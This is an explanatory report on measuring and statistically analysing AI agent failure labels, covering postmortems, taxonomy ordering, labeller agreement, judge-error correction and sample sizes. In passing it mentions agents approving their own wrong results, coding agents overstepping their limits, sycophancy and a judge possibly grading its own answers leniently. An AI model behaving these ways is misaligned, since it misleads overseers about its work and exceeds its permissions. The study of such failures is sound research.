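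People noticed about 70% of these silent failures by looking at what the assistant delivered, rather than through tests or audits. Some lasted 13 hours and others up to 60 days. The team later examined 15 of the incidents and concluded that its audits would have prevented none of them but could stop 87% from recurring. Because the study covers 22 incidents from a single assistant, it is better evidence that such failures exist than of how common they are elsewhere.

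Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three faults in its servers that degraded Claude's answers during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so the answer to a question in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third, a bug in a compiler (software that translates code for the processor), sometimes made the system drop the most probable token when choosing the next one.

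The servers were no longer drawing tokens from the intended distribution, so this was not ordinary sampling variance. The users' prompts were not at fault, and the models hadn't changed. Someone reading only the transcripts would have seen worse answers and might well have blamed the model or bad luck.

Repeating the request wouldn't necessarily have exposed the routing fault either. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one, so several failures in a row could look like model weakness. Anthropic's evaluations also didn't detect the degradation that users were reporting.

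Incident records leave out failures that nobody notices or that a user fixes by trying again. Teams are more likely to investigate failures that are costly, embarrassing or frequent. Postmortems can reveal a cause that no transcript reader would have considered, but the share of postmortems with that cause may therefore be far from its share of all failures. The records also rarely include successful runs, which a researcher needs to judge whether a pattern is related to failure.

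### From a pattern to a cause

Sebin and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones, as David and colleagues do in Semantic Feature Analysis. On IT-Bench, more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. This is unsurprising because an engineer diagnosing an outage may check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked. Counting only failed runs could have made repetition look like a leading cause of failure.

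Incorrect verification, in which the agent approves a wrong result, looks more serious. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives its frequency in failed and successful runs for the same three models. These rates can be turned into the chance that a run with the label is a failure:

P(failure given the label) = f·r / (f·r + s·(1 − r))

Here f is the share of failed runs with the label, s is the share of successful runs with it, and r is the overall failure rate. The last column below assumes that half of all runs fail.

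| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label | Chance of failure given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 65% |

GPT-OSS-120B has the highest rate of incorrect verification among failed runs, but the label is most informative for Gemini-3-Flash, because few of that model's successful runs have it. If GPT-OSS-120B failed nine runs out of ten, a run with the label would have a 94% chance of being a failure, only slightly above the 90% for all its runs.

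Part of the association between incorrect verification and failure also follows from the definition. An agent can approve a wrong result only if it has produced one, and wrong results make runs fail. The label can still appear in a successful run if the agent approves a mistake and corrects it later. This may be why Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure but also list it among the problems agents can recover from.

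A failure category's name can be misleading too. MAST classes loss of conversation history as a problem of specification or system design. On IT-Bench, it occurred in 24% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, 7% with Kimi-K2 and none with Gemini-3-Flash. If the agents were otherwise the same, changing the model was enough to eliminate the failure in these runs, without any change to the system design.

Fei and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. The same patterns recurred in all eight of their research agents, so they attribute the deficit to the models and not to any particular harness. But six of the eight used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model was tested in more than one harness. All eight also worked on the same tasks, with nobody outside the run checking their methods. The shared patterns could therefore come from the models, the set-up or both.

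Intervening on a system provides stronger evidence than counting labels. Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. The original system solved 8. With clearer instructions about each agent's role it solved 11, and with a redesigned workflow it solved 13. These are net reductions of 3 and 5 from the original 24 failures, or attributable fractions of about 13% and 21%. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, but these fractions estimate what the changes would prevent, unlike the 42% of labels that fall under specification.

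Redesigning the workflow gained 15.6 percentage points. Sebin and colleagues later cited that figure as roughly the most that prompt changes could achieve, although rewriting the role instructions had gained only 9.4 points.

Ma and colleagues checked their labels by designing a repair for each of the more common causes and trying it on failures with matching and non-matching labels. The matching repair worked best, rescuing 90.1% of the failures labelled as formatting errors and 96.3% of those labelled as language or encoding defects. But repairs for limits of knowledge or reasoning also rescued some of the formatting failures, as expected if some failures have more than one cause. Some of the rescued runs might also have succeeded if rerun without a repair.

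They also introduced each problem deliberately. Formatting errors made the systems fail in 89.5% of cases, usually by stopping the run, and errors in planning actions made them fail in 79.7%. This is good evidence that both problems can cause failure, but it doesn't show what share of failures each one causes in practice, which also depends on how often agents make these errors.

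## How labelling rules and labellers change the percentages

Changing the labelling rule or the labeller can produce very different percentages for the same failures. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured both effects. Twelve models answered 22 school-level maths word problems, each in nine languages (eleven languages in all). This gave 2,316 usable records, including 1,546 failures.

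A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the correct one and checked separately for evidence of each type of failure. Beesetty was mainly interested in compositional collapse, in which a model identifies an important part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it. At first, collapse seemed to be the most common failure in all twelve models.

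### Which category comes first

The judge found evidence for more than one type of failure in 775 of the 1,546 cases (50.1%). Almost all of these showed both collapse and reasoning drift, in which the early steps are right and a later mistake spreads through the rest of the solution. To give each failure a single label, Beesetty's software tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match.

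Collapse was checked first, so every failure with any evidence of it was labelled collapse, 76.4% of the total. When Beesetty moved collapse to the end, only failures that fitted no earlier category got that label, and its share fell to 26.4%. Collapse was the most common label in three of the six orders that could make a difference, and drift was the most common in the other three. Checking for drift before collapse was enough to change the most common label in eleven of the twelve models, including three of the four below.

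| Model | Most common label, collapse tested first | Most common label, drift tested first | Failures with evidence for several types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% | 38.7% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% | 72.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% | 10.9% |

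The exception, Claude Sonnet 5, was also the judge. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or it may have labelled doubtful cases differently when the answers were its own.

When a failure fits more than one category, the order of the tests decides which label it gets, just as the labeller's rule did for the 20 failures that fit both instructions and sampling. The same will happen with agents whenever categories overlap and each run gets only one label. Overlap is common, since failed IT-Bench runs averaged more than two types of failure each.

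Allowing several labels per run removes the problem of order, but the labeller still needs a rule for doubtful cases. *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of agents that combine several skills, instructs its judge to include a category even if the failure matches it only partially. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 6,028 agent runs on hard tasks, uses different defaults for different categories. Its judge should lean towards applying the missing-deliverable label if there are strong signs that the agent delivered nothing, but if the instructions may have been underspecified, the rule is "when in doubt, output 'no match'". Both defaults are defensible, but together they make missing deliverables look more common relative to unclear instructions.

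### Measuring agreement

Beesetty also asked native speakers of all eleven languages to review 179 of the answers. In 97.8% of cases, they agreed with the judge about whether the answer was correct. They also used a short definition and an example to decide whether each of the 142 answers they considered wrong was a collapse.

| | Judge: collapse | Judge: not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: collapse | 38 | 14 | 52 |
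| Reviewer: not collapse | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| Total | 94 | 48 | 142 |

The reviewers and the judge agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, or 50.7%. But two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. The judge chose collapse for 66.2% of the answers and the reviewers for 36.6%, so with no relationship between their choices they would still have agreed on 45.7%. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the labellers achieved:

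κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09

Beesetty's exact figure is 0.093, compared with 0.932 for whether the answer was correct.

For a rare category, high overall agreement can be misleading. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two reviewers independently looked for defects in 80 conversations and agreed on 72 of them, or 90%. In 64 of those 72, neither found a defect. One reviewer flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with only 8 in common, so they agreed on half of the 16 conversations that either flagged. Kappa was 0.61, and the estimated defect rate was 19% or 11% depending on the reviewer.

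Kappa, by contrast, can be misleadingly low when nearly every label is the same, because chance agreement is then close to 100% and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports this problem for labels of whether coding agents overstepped their limits, which was rare by some of the paper's measures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators agreed on 74.2% of 120 customer-service runs, but kappa was only 0.306. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.595. For Beesetty's 142 answers, AC1 was 0.015, so kappa's sensitivity to lopsided labels doesn't explain its low value there. Publishing the full table of counts is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

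Agreement figures also have sampling error, and researchers often base them on very few cases. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two annotators classify how well an interpretability method explained model failures. The paper reports Wilson intervals, a kind of confidence interval for percentages.

| Cases | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 71.4% | 50.0% to 86.2% |
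| 16 | 50.0% | 28.0% to 72.0% |

These intervals overlap so much that the two sets may have been equally hard to label. After the annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on 88.2% of 34 cases from another benchmark.

### The same judge with different instructions

The kappa of 0.093 came from a problem with the judge or its instructions, since people could apply the collapse category fairly consistently. To check whether the category was too vague, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. The second group marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, while neither agreed with the judge at more than 0.094.

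Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the human reviewers' instructions. On the 106 answers that both the model and the reviewers could classify, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost as high as the agreement between people. The model had been applying the label too often, but it now found collapse in 44.3% of these answers, much closer to the reviewers' rates of about 41%.

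The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original definition of collapse included parts of a problem that the model had invented, while the human version covered only parts it had noticed. The original prompt asked the judge to search every answer for every type of failure, which may have encouraged it to find some. It also gave no example and told the judge to assess the reasoning against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four together, so their separate effects are unknown. The human labellers and the re-prompted judge had also seen the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of collapse.

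A team that labels agent failures therefore can't tell much about how reliable the labels are from the name of the judge model. Two teams could use the same model and the same category names and still get very different percentages.

### Faulty tests that look like faulty reasoning

The original judge had found 1.81 times as many collapses as the first group of reviewers. Much of this gap came from the Bengali and Chinese translations of a problem about puppies. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", and the correct answer is 89%, because 801 of the 900 puppies have spots. The translations leave out "with spots", so a model that reads them correctly finds only 99 spotted puppies and answers 11%.

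All twelve models failed these problems every time in both languages. The judge compared their answers with the reference answer of 89% and usually labelled them as collapse, meaning that the model had noticed Ibrahim's puppies and then mishandled them. It gave this label to 27 of the 32 reviewed answers, while the two groups of human reviewers gave it to 4 and 8. One reviewer explained that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention spots.

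Without the problem set that contained these two, the judge found only 1.17 times as many collapses as the reviewers did. But kappa rose only to 0.180, so the faulty translations don't explain most of the disagreement about individual answers.

Agents face the same risk when a test checks for something the task never mentioned and the taxonomy has no heading for faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with the coffee agent's judge, which could mark a conversation down only for its handling of the customer's intent, its brand voice or its personalisation. In 114 conversations, the judge's notes described a problem with the shopping cart or the order confirmation, but it filed 113 of them under brand voice. A manager who saw only the totals might have rewritten the agent's tone of voice instead of fixing those problems.

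### How far this applies to agents

Beesetty's maths problems had only eight underlying structures, and the study tested one taxonomy with one original judge prompt. Beesetty therefore only hypothesises that other taxonomies have similar flaws. Agent runs are longer than maths answers and contain tool results that a labeller can check, so labellers could agree more or less often on agent runs.

Evidence suggests that the reasons for an agent's failure are also harder to label than the failure itself. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), judge models agreed fairly well on whether a failure was drift. Their agreement on why the wrong fact had prevailed was close to chance, with a kappa between 0.00 and 0.09 on every benchmark. In *ATBench* (2026), three human annotators labelled 50 unsafe agent runs. On average, they matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for the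 source of the risk, but only 67.3% of the time for how the agent had failed.

An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between categories. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, classified 30,000 answers to reasoning questions, again not agent runs. Two people labelled 300 of them with a kappa of 0.906. The researchers then compared two judge passes over another 600. Overall agreement was 71.3%, but it varied widely:

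| Category | Answers | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 227 | 90.3% |
| Skipping required steps | 155 | 80.6% |
| Accepting a false premise | 85 | 38.8% |
| Continuing past the right answer | 13 | 7.7% |
| Early error that spreads | 36 | 0% |

The category with no agreement most resembles drift in an agent. Its share of one small model's wrong answers appeared to fall from 15.8% to 0.2% when the researchers stored the model's weights at lower precision. They call this result only suggestive, because a second judge hadn't confirmed any of the labels.

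Dropping unreliable categories is more cautious, but it leaves gaps. *Harbor-Index* excluded its category for underspecified instructions because the judge's agreement with the reference labels was too low (kappa below 0.5). Its results therefore don't show how often unclear instructions contributed to failures, which may have been often.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose that 20 of 100 failures involve ambiguous instructions. A judge catches 80% of these, which is 16, and wrongly flags 15% of the other 80, which is 12. It reports a share of 28%, although the true share is 20%. The reported share is too high because the judge wrongly flags 12 failures but misses only 4, since far more failures don't involve ambiguity than do.

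The proportion of true cases that the judge catches is its sensitivity, here 0.80. The proportion of other cases that it correctly leaves alone is its specificity, here 0.85. If both are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, recovers the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

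true share = (0.28 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the judge's labels with people's labels on a sample of runs, and a small sample can make the correction very unreliable. If the team's specificity estimate of 0.85 had come from 20 runs without ambiguity, the judge would have labelled 17 of them correctly. With 16 correct, the corrected share would be 13%, and with 18 it would be 26%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) repeatedly varies the estimated error rates within their sampling error and includes the resulting spread in its confidence intervals.

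The corrected share can be negative if the judge flags fewer cases than its false alarms alone should produce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The judge then flags true and false cases equally often, so its reported share contains no information about the true share, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result is already unstable when the sum is slightly above 1. A judge that flags nothing is no more useful. The automatic quality check on the coffee agent passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 defects,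 and no formula could have recovered those defects from a reported rate of zero.

Researchers who reuse the same sensitivity and specificity for several agents also assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on each of them. The error rates of Beesetty's judge varied even between different maths problems. People supply the reference labels, so the correction estimates the share those people would have reported. If they misunderstand why an agent failed, the corrected percentage will reflect their mistake.

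### Making a taxonomy reliable enough to use

Beesetty doesn't conclude that researchers should abandon failure taxonomies. The two groups of reviewers agreed reasonably well after reading a short definition, and better definitions can raise agreement further. MAST's annotators agreed much more after several rounds, and Fei and colleagues needed five rounds to reach a kappa of 0.85 on 50 research-agent runs. In Luan, Yu and colleagues' *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 on the main category of 536 agent failures.

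Percentages can also be more reliable than the individual labels behind them, because opposite mistakes cancel out. The judge in the catalogue study made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its overall rate was just 4 percentage points too low. Those 24 wrong labels may be acceptable to a team that wants to know roughly how common a problem is, but not to one that plans to fix the individual runs under a label.

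Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models. The first is to change the order in which the categories are tested. If the most common failure type changes, the researcher should instead report how many failures show any evidence of each type. The second is to report how often categories overlap. These two checks use labels that already exist, so they take very little work.

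The third is to have people label an independent sample that includes the hard cases. The first six languages Beesetty got back were the ones in which the models did best, and in that sample the judge and the reviewers found collapse at almost the same rate, 62.1% and 58.6%. The large gap appeared only when the remaining languages arrived. Agreement between judge models can't replace human labels, because the models can make the same mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the original judge at a kappa of 0.333 but with the two groups of people at only 0.064 and 0.090. Beesetty particularly recommends a second group of human labellers, since one group alone would have made collapse look like an unusable category.

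The fourth check applies when a judge uses a label much more often than people do. The researcher should read the cases that cause the difference before reporting it as a bias in the judge. For an agent, that means reading the task and the test as well as the trajectory, since the task or the test could contain the equivalent of the missing spots.

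## What twenty or fifty failures can show

Suppose the team with 20 failed runs has labelled all of them correctly: 9 under prompt ambiguity (45%), 6 under token-level drift (30%) and 5 under sampling variance (25%). If these are the agent's only failures so far, the shares are exact for that period. But to decide what to fix, the team needs the shares among future failures, and the next 20 could easily split differently.

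The confidence intervals below measure this uncertainty, assuming the 20 runs are independent and a random sample of the agent's failures. They don't account for labelling errors, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

### Intervals for a single share

For small samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. If k of n failures have a label, so that p = k/n, the limits of the Wilson interval are

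[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 9 failures out of 20, this gives 45.8% plus or minus 20.0 percentage points, or about 26% to 66%. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples with nearly the same shares. Fifty failures can't split exactly 45/30/25, so that column uses counts of 23, 15 and 12.

| Label | 20 failures | 50 failures | 200 failures |
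|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ambiguity | 26% to 66% | 33% to 60% | 38% to 52% |
| Token-level drift | 15% to 52% | 19% to 44% | 24% to 37% |
| Sampling variance | 11% to 47% | 14% to 37% | 20% to 31% |

With a sample of 20 failures, ambiguity could account for anywhere from a quarter to two thirds of the agent's failures. The intervals for all three labels include 33%, so the labels could be equally common.

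Collecting more failures improves the estimate slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that halving an error bar takes about four times as many repeated runs. Going from 20 failures to 200 narrows the interval for ambiguity from 40 percentage points to 14.

### The gap between two labels

The team will probably care most about whether ambiguity really is more common than drift. Ambiguity leads by 15 points, but the two shares come from the same 20 runs, and every failure that goes under one label is unavailable to the other. When one share is too high by chance, the other therefore tends to be too low, which makes the gap between them especially variable. Goodman (1965), in *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, uses a formula that allows for this:

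variance of the gap = (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n

Here the formula gives (0.45 + 0.30 − 0.0225) / 20 = 0.0364. The standard error is the square root of this, 19 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from a 22-point lead for drift to a 52-point lead for ambiguity.

A coin-tossing calculation, known as the sign test, leads to the same conclusion. If the two labels were equally common, each of the 15 failures with one of these labels would be equally likely to have either. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin split 9 to 6 or more unevenly about 61% of the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the sign test agrees closely with the variance formula in large samples.

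With 50 failures, the interval for the gap is −8 to +40 points, so the order is still uncertain. With 200, it is +3 to +27. But that assumes the sample happens to show a gap of 15 points, and even if this is the true gap, many samples will show a smaller one. Researchers therefore usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (p₁ − p₂)²

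| True shares of the two labels | Gap | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 35% | 5 points | about 2,350 |
| 45% and 30% | 15 points | about 250 |
| 50% and 20% | 30 points | about 53 |

An agent that fails a third of the time needs about 750 runs to produce 250 failures. With 20 failures, the chance of detecting a true gap of 15 percentage points is about 12%, and with 200 it is about 70%.

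### Why the usual formula fails in small samples

The most common confidence interval for a percentage is simpler than Wilson's:

p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. For 9 failures out of 20, it gives 23% to 67%, which is close to the Wilson interval. It does much worse for rare categories. For 1 failure out of 20, it gives −5% to 15%, although a share can't be negative. For 0 out of 20, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the category never occurs.

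Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question tool-use test in which agents spell words by calling a separate tool for each letter. They then simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times to estimate how much the result varies, was also unreliable, because resampling a small dataset can't add cases the dataset lacks.

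There are several better options. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time in samples of any size, but it is usually wider than necessary. For 9 out of 20, it runs from 23% to 68%. A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which shares are plausible and updates it with the data. If every share from 0% to 100% is assumed equally plausible, the interval for 9 out of 20 is 26% to 66%, the same as Wilson's to the nearest percentage point. Under its starting assumption, a Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true share, which is what people often wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

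### When a category has no failures

If none of the 20 failures was due to, say, a tool timing out, timeouts could still be fairly common. When a category's true share is q, the chance that 20 independent failures include none of it is (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A category that causes one failure in eight could be missing from a sample of 20 failures. At 95% confidence, a category that never appears could still cause up to about 6% of failures if the sample has 50, and 1.5% if it has 200. To rule out a share of 5% or more, the team would need 59 failures with none in that category.

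This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper side. The two-sided exact interval splits that risk between its two ends, which raises the upper limit to about 17%.

Either limit applies only if the labellers were looking for the category. The team left model weakness out of its table, so it can't conclude that model weakness caused fewer than 14% of its failures.

### Choosing the largest category after seeing the counts

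The team singled out ambiguity only after seeing that it had the highest count, and the highest count in a small sample tends to overstate that label's true share. If the three labels were equally common, each would account for 33% of failures in the long run. But in samples of 20, the label with the most failures would have an average share of 44%, and it would reach at least 9 failures in 56% of samples. The team's 45% for ambiguity is almost exactly what three equally common labels would produce on average.

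A longer list of categories makes the problem worse, because more categories could come out on top by luck. One solution is to choose a category using the first sample and estimate its share from a fresh sample. If no fresh sample is available, simultaneous intervals are a partial remedy. Each ordinary 95% interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true share, so with three categories the chance that at least one interval misses could be as high as 15%. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain their true shares at once about 95% of the time.

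Goodman's method divides the 5% risk equally among the categories. For three labels, it replaces 1.96 in the Wilson formula with 2.39. The intervals for the 20 failures become 23% to 70% for ambiguity, 12% to 57% for drift and 9% to 52% for sampling variance. Three labels also make three pairs, so the same 2.39 applies when comparing them. The interval for ambiguity's lead over drift becomes −31 to +61 percentage points. With 200 failures in the same proportions, it would be about +1 to +29, with the lower end barely above zero.

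Goodman demonstrated the method on 870 failed machines with ten modes of failure. The most common mode accounted for 297 machines, with an interval of 30% to 38%, and the second for 173, with an interval of 17% to 24%. The intervals have a joint confidence level of 90%. The gap between the two modes is about the same size as the one in the team's table, but their order is clear because Goodman had more than forty times as many failures.

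Goodman's intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. May and Johnson, in *Constructing two-sided simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions*, explain that such methods need an expected count of at least 5 in each category. The team's table just meets this condition, but 20 failures spread over the 14 types in MAST would average fewer than two per type. For many categories of similar size, May and Johnson recommend Sison and Glaz's 1995 method. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, that method gives every category an interval of the same width, except where an interval reaches 0 or 1. It is therefore less suited to a breakdown with one dominant category and several rare ones.

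Researchers can also calculate which ranks a category could plausibly hold. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) develops a method for this and applies it to political parties. In the team's sample of 20, no gap between labels is clearly different from zero, so each label could be first, second or third. With 200 failures, ambiguity is first, but drift and sampling variance could be in either order. The paper also warns against using the bootstrap for the gaps themselves. In some cases with samples of 20 or fewer and very rare categories, bootstrap intervals contained all the true gaps less than 40% of the time.

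### Several failures from the same task

The calculations so far assume 20 independent failures. Suppose instead that they come from five tasks, with four failed runs each. If one task has an ambiguous date in its instructions, all four of its failures may get the ambiguity label, and the last three add little information.

The effective sample size is the number of independent failures that would be equally informative:

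effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of failures per task, and ρ is the within-task correlation, which is 1 if failures on the same task always get the same label and 0 if they are no more alike than failures on different tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 failures carry as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent ones. Using 8 instead of 20 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for ambiguity to about 18% to 75%.

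Running the same tasks again can't solve this problem. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size never exceeds 5 / 0.5 = 10, even after thousands of runs.

A correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question is realistic for success and failure. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran search agents and other models 64 times on each question from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA and between 0.50 and 0.74 on FRAMES. They didn't measure the correlation for causes of failure, which could be higher because an ambiguous instruction is the same in every run of a task.

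Correlation between runs can greatly increase the uncertainty. GPT-4o with web search answered 22.7% of GAIA's 53 easiest questions correctly, over 3,392 runs. Mustahsan and colleagues begin with a standard-error formula that treats every run as independent, which would give a margin of 1.4 points. They report an interval of 14.0% to 31.4%, a margin of 8.7 points. With the measured correlation of 0.56, the 3,392 runs were equivalent to only about 93 independent ones.

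Correcting for correlation is difficult in small samples. On the same questions, the estimated correlation was 0.65 with two runs per question and 0.56 with 64, because a few lucky or unlucky runs can make questions look more different than they are. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, Wilson intervals were too narrow. Intervals from a standard correction for grouping were also too narrow unless there was a lot of data. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. The range of 18% to 75% is therefore only a rough estimate.

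### More tasks or more runs

Wang separates two sources of uncertainty in a test score. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same task. The law of total variance says how they combine. If A is the result of a run, x is the task and ε stands for the randomness within the run, then

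Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A])

The first term is the variance of the tasks' average results, and the second is the average variance between runs of the same task. For results that are either success or failure, this becomes

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the success rate on task i and p̄ is the average over all tasks. The two agents in the earlier comparison of pass@3 and pass^3 both average 50%, so both have a total variance of 0.25. For the one that always solves the same half of its tasks, this is all data noise, and repeating a task adds no information. For the one with an even chance on every task, it is all prediction noise, and repeating an old task is as informative as running a new one.

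The formula also works for labels, with A equal to 1 when a failure has the ambiguity label and 0 when it doesn't. For a share of 45% and a within-task correlation of 0.5, the total variance is 0.2475, and each source contributes half. With n tasks and m failures from each, the variance of the estimated share is

data variance / n + prediction variance / (n × m)

| Sample | Failures to label | Standard error |
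|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 4 failures each | 20 | 17.6 points |
| 5 tasks, 8 failures each | 40 | 16.7 points |
| 10 tasks, 4 failures each | 40 | 12.4 points |
| 20 tasks, 1 failure each | 20 | 11.1 points |
| 40 tasks, 1 failure each | 40 | 7.9 points |

Doubling the number of runs on the original five tasks hardly improves the estimate. Labelling one failure from each of 20 tasks gives a more precise estimate than labelling eight from each of five, with half the work. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the general rule that a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many different tasks as possible, repeating tasks only when there are no new ones left.

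Some researchers report only one of the two kinds of noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Those intervals estimate how much the score would vary if the same tasks were run again, but not how much it would vary with different tasks.

Repeated runs are the better choice when the team cares only about a fixed set of tasks, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. They can also help a lot when a developer compares two agents, or two versions of one agent, on the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both, so subtracting one result from the other cancels much of the data noise. Averaging several runs per task reduces prediction noise, which was larger than the remaining data noise in most of the tests Wang examined.

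Wang estimates that two typical models must score about 11 points apart on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. This assumes the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. A team testing whether new instructions reduce failures can likewise run the old and new instructions several times on the same tasks and compare the results task by task.

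Some tasks also have to be repeated to find out how far runs of the same task agree. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each and a budget for only 1,100 runs. They run every task once and use the other 220 runs to repeat a random quarter of the tasks. If the repeats usually agree with the original runs, the runs left out would probably have agreed too, and the confidence interval can be narrower. In a replay of recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding test, this design gave narrower intervals than choosing runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction was 30.6%. These intervals are for the score on the planned runs, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

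A task with mixed outcomes needs more repeats than one that always fails. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* describes a method that gives more runs to tasks whose results vary most. This reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% to 33.6%, depending on the budget, compared with giving every task the same number of runs.

### Finding a category and estimating its share

A sample can be large enough to reveal most kinds of failure but too small to measure how common they are. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which several models debated a question or worked together on code. Their taxonomy has 6 broad, 11 intermediate and 26 detailed categories. They drew random samples of different sizes and counted how many categories appeared, averaging over ten draws for each size below 3,211.

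| Failed runs sampled | Broad and intermediate categories found | Detailed categories found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% | 100% |

The categories that took longest to appear were very rare. Misreading the output of a tool occurred in 14 of the 3,211 runs, refusing to revise a position in 5, and sycophancy in 1. A random sample of 50 runs has about a 20% chance of including a category that occurs in 14 runs, and less than a 2% chance of including one that occurs once.

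The last row has to reach 100%, because Pitre and colleagues built the taxonomy from the same 3,211 runs. The test also assumes the categories already exist. A person reading 50 runs without a list would have to recognise each pattern as a distinct kind of failure, which is harder than finding an example of a known one.

A team needs far fewer failed runs to find a category than to estimate its share. A category that accounts for 10% of failures has an 88% chance of appearing at least once among 20. If it appears exactly once, the team knows that it exists, but the Wilson interval for its share is about 1% to 24%.

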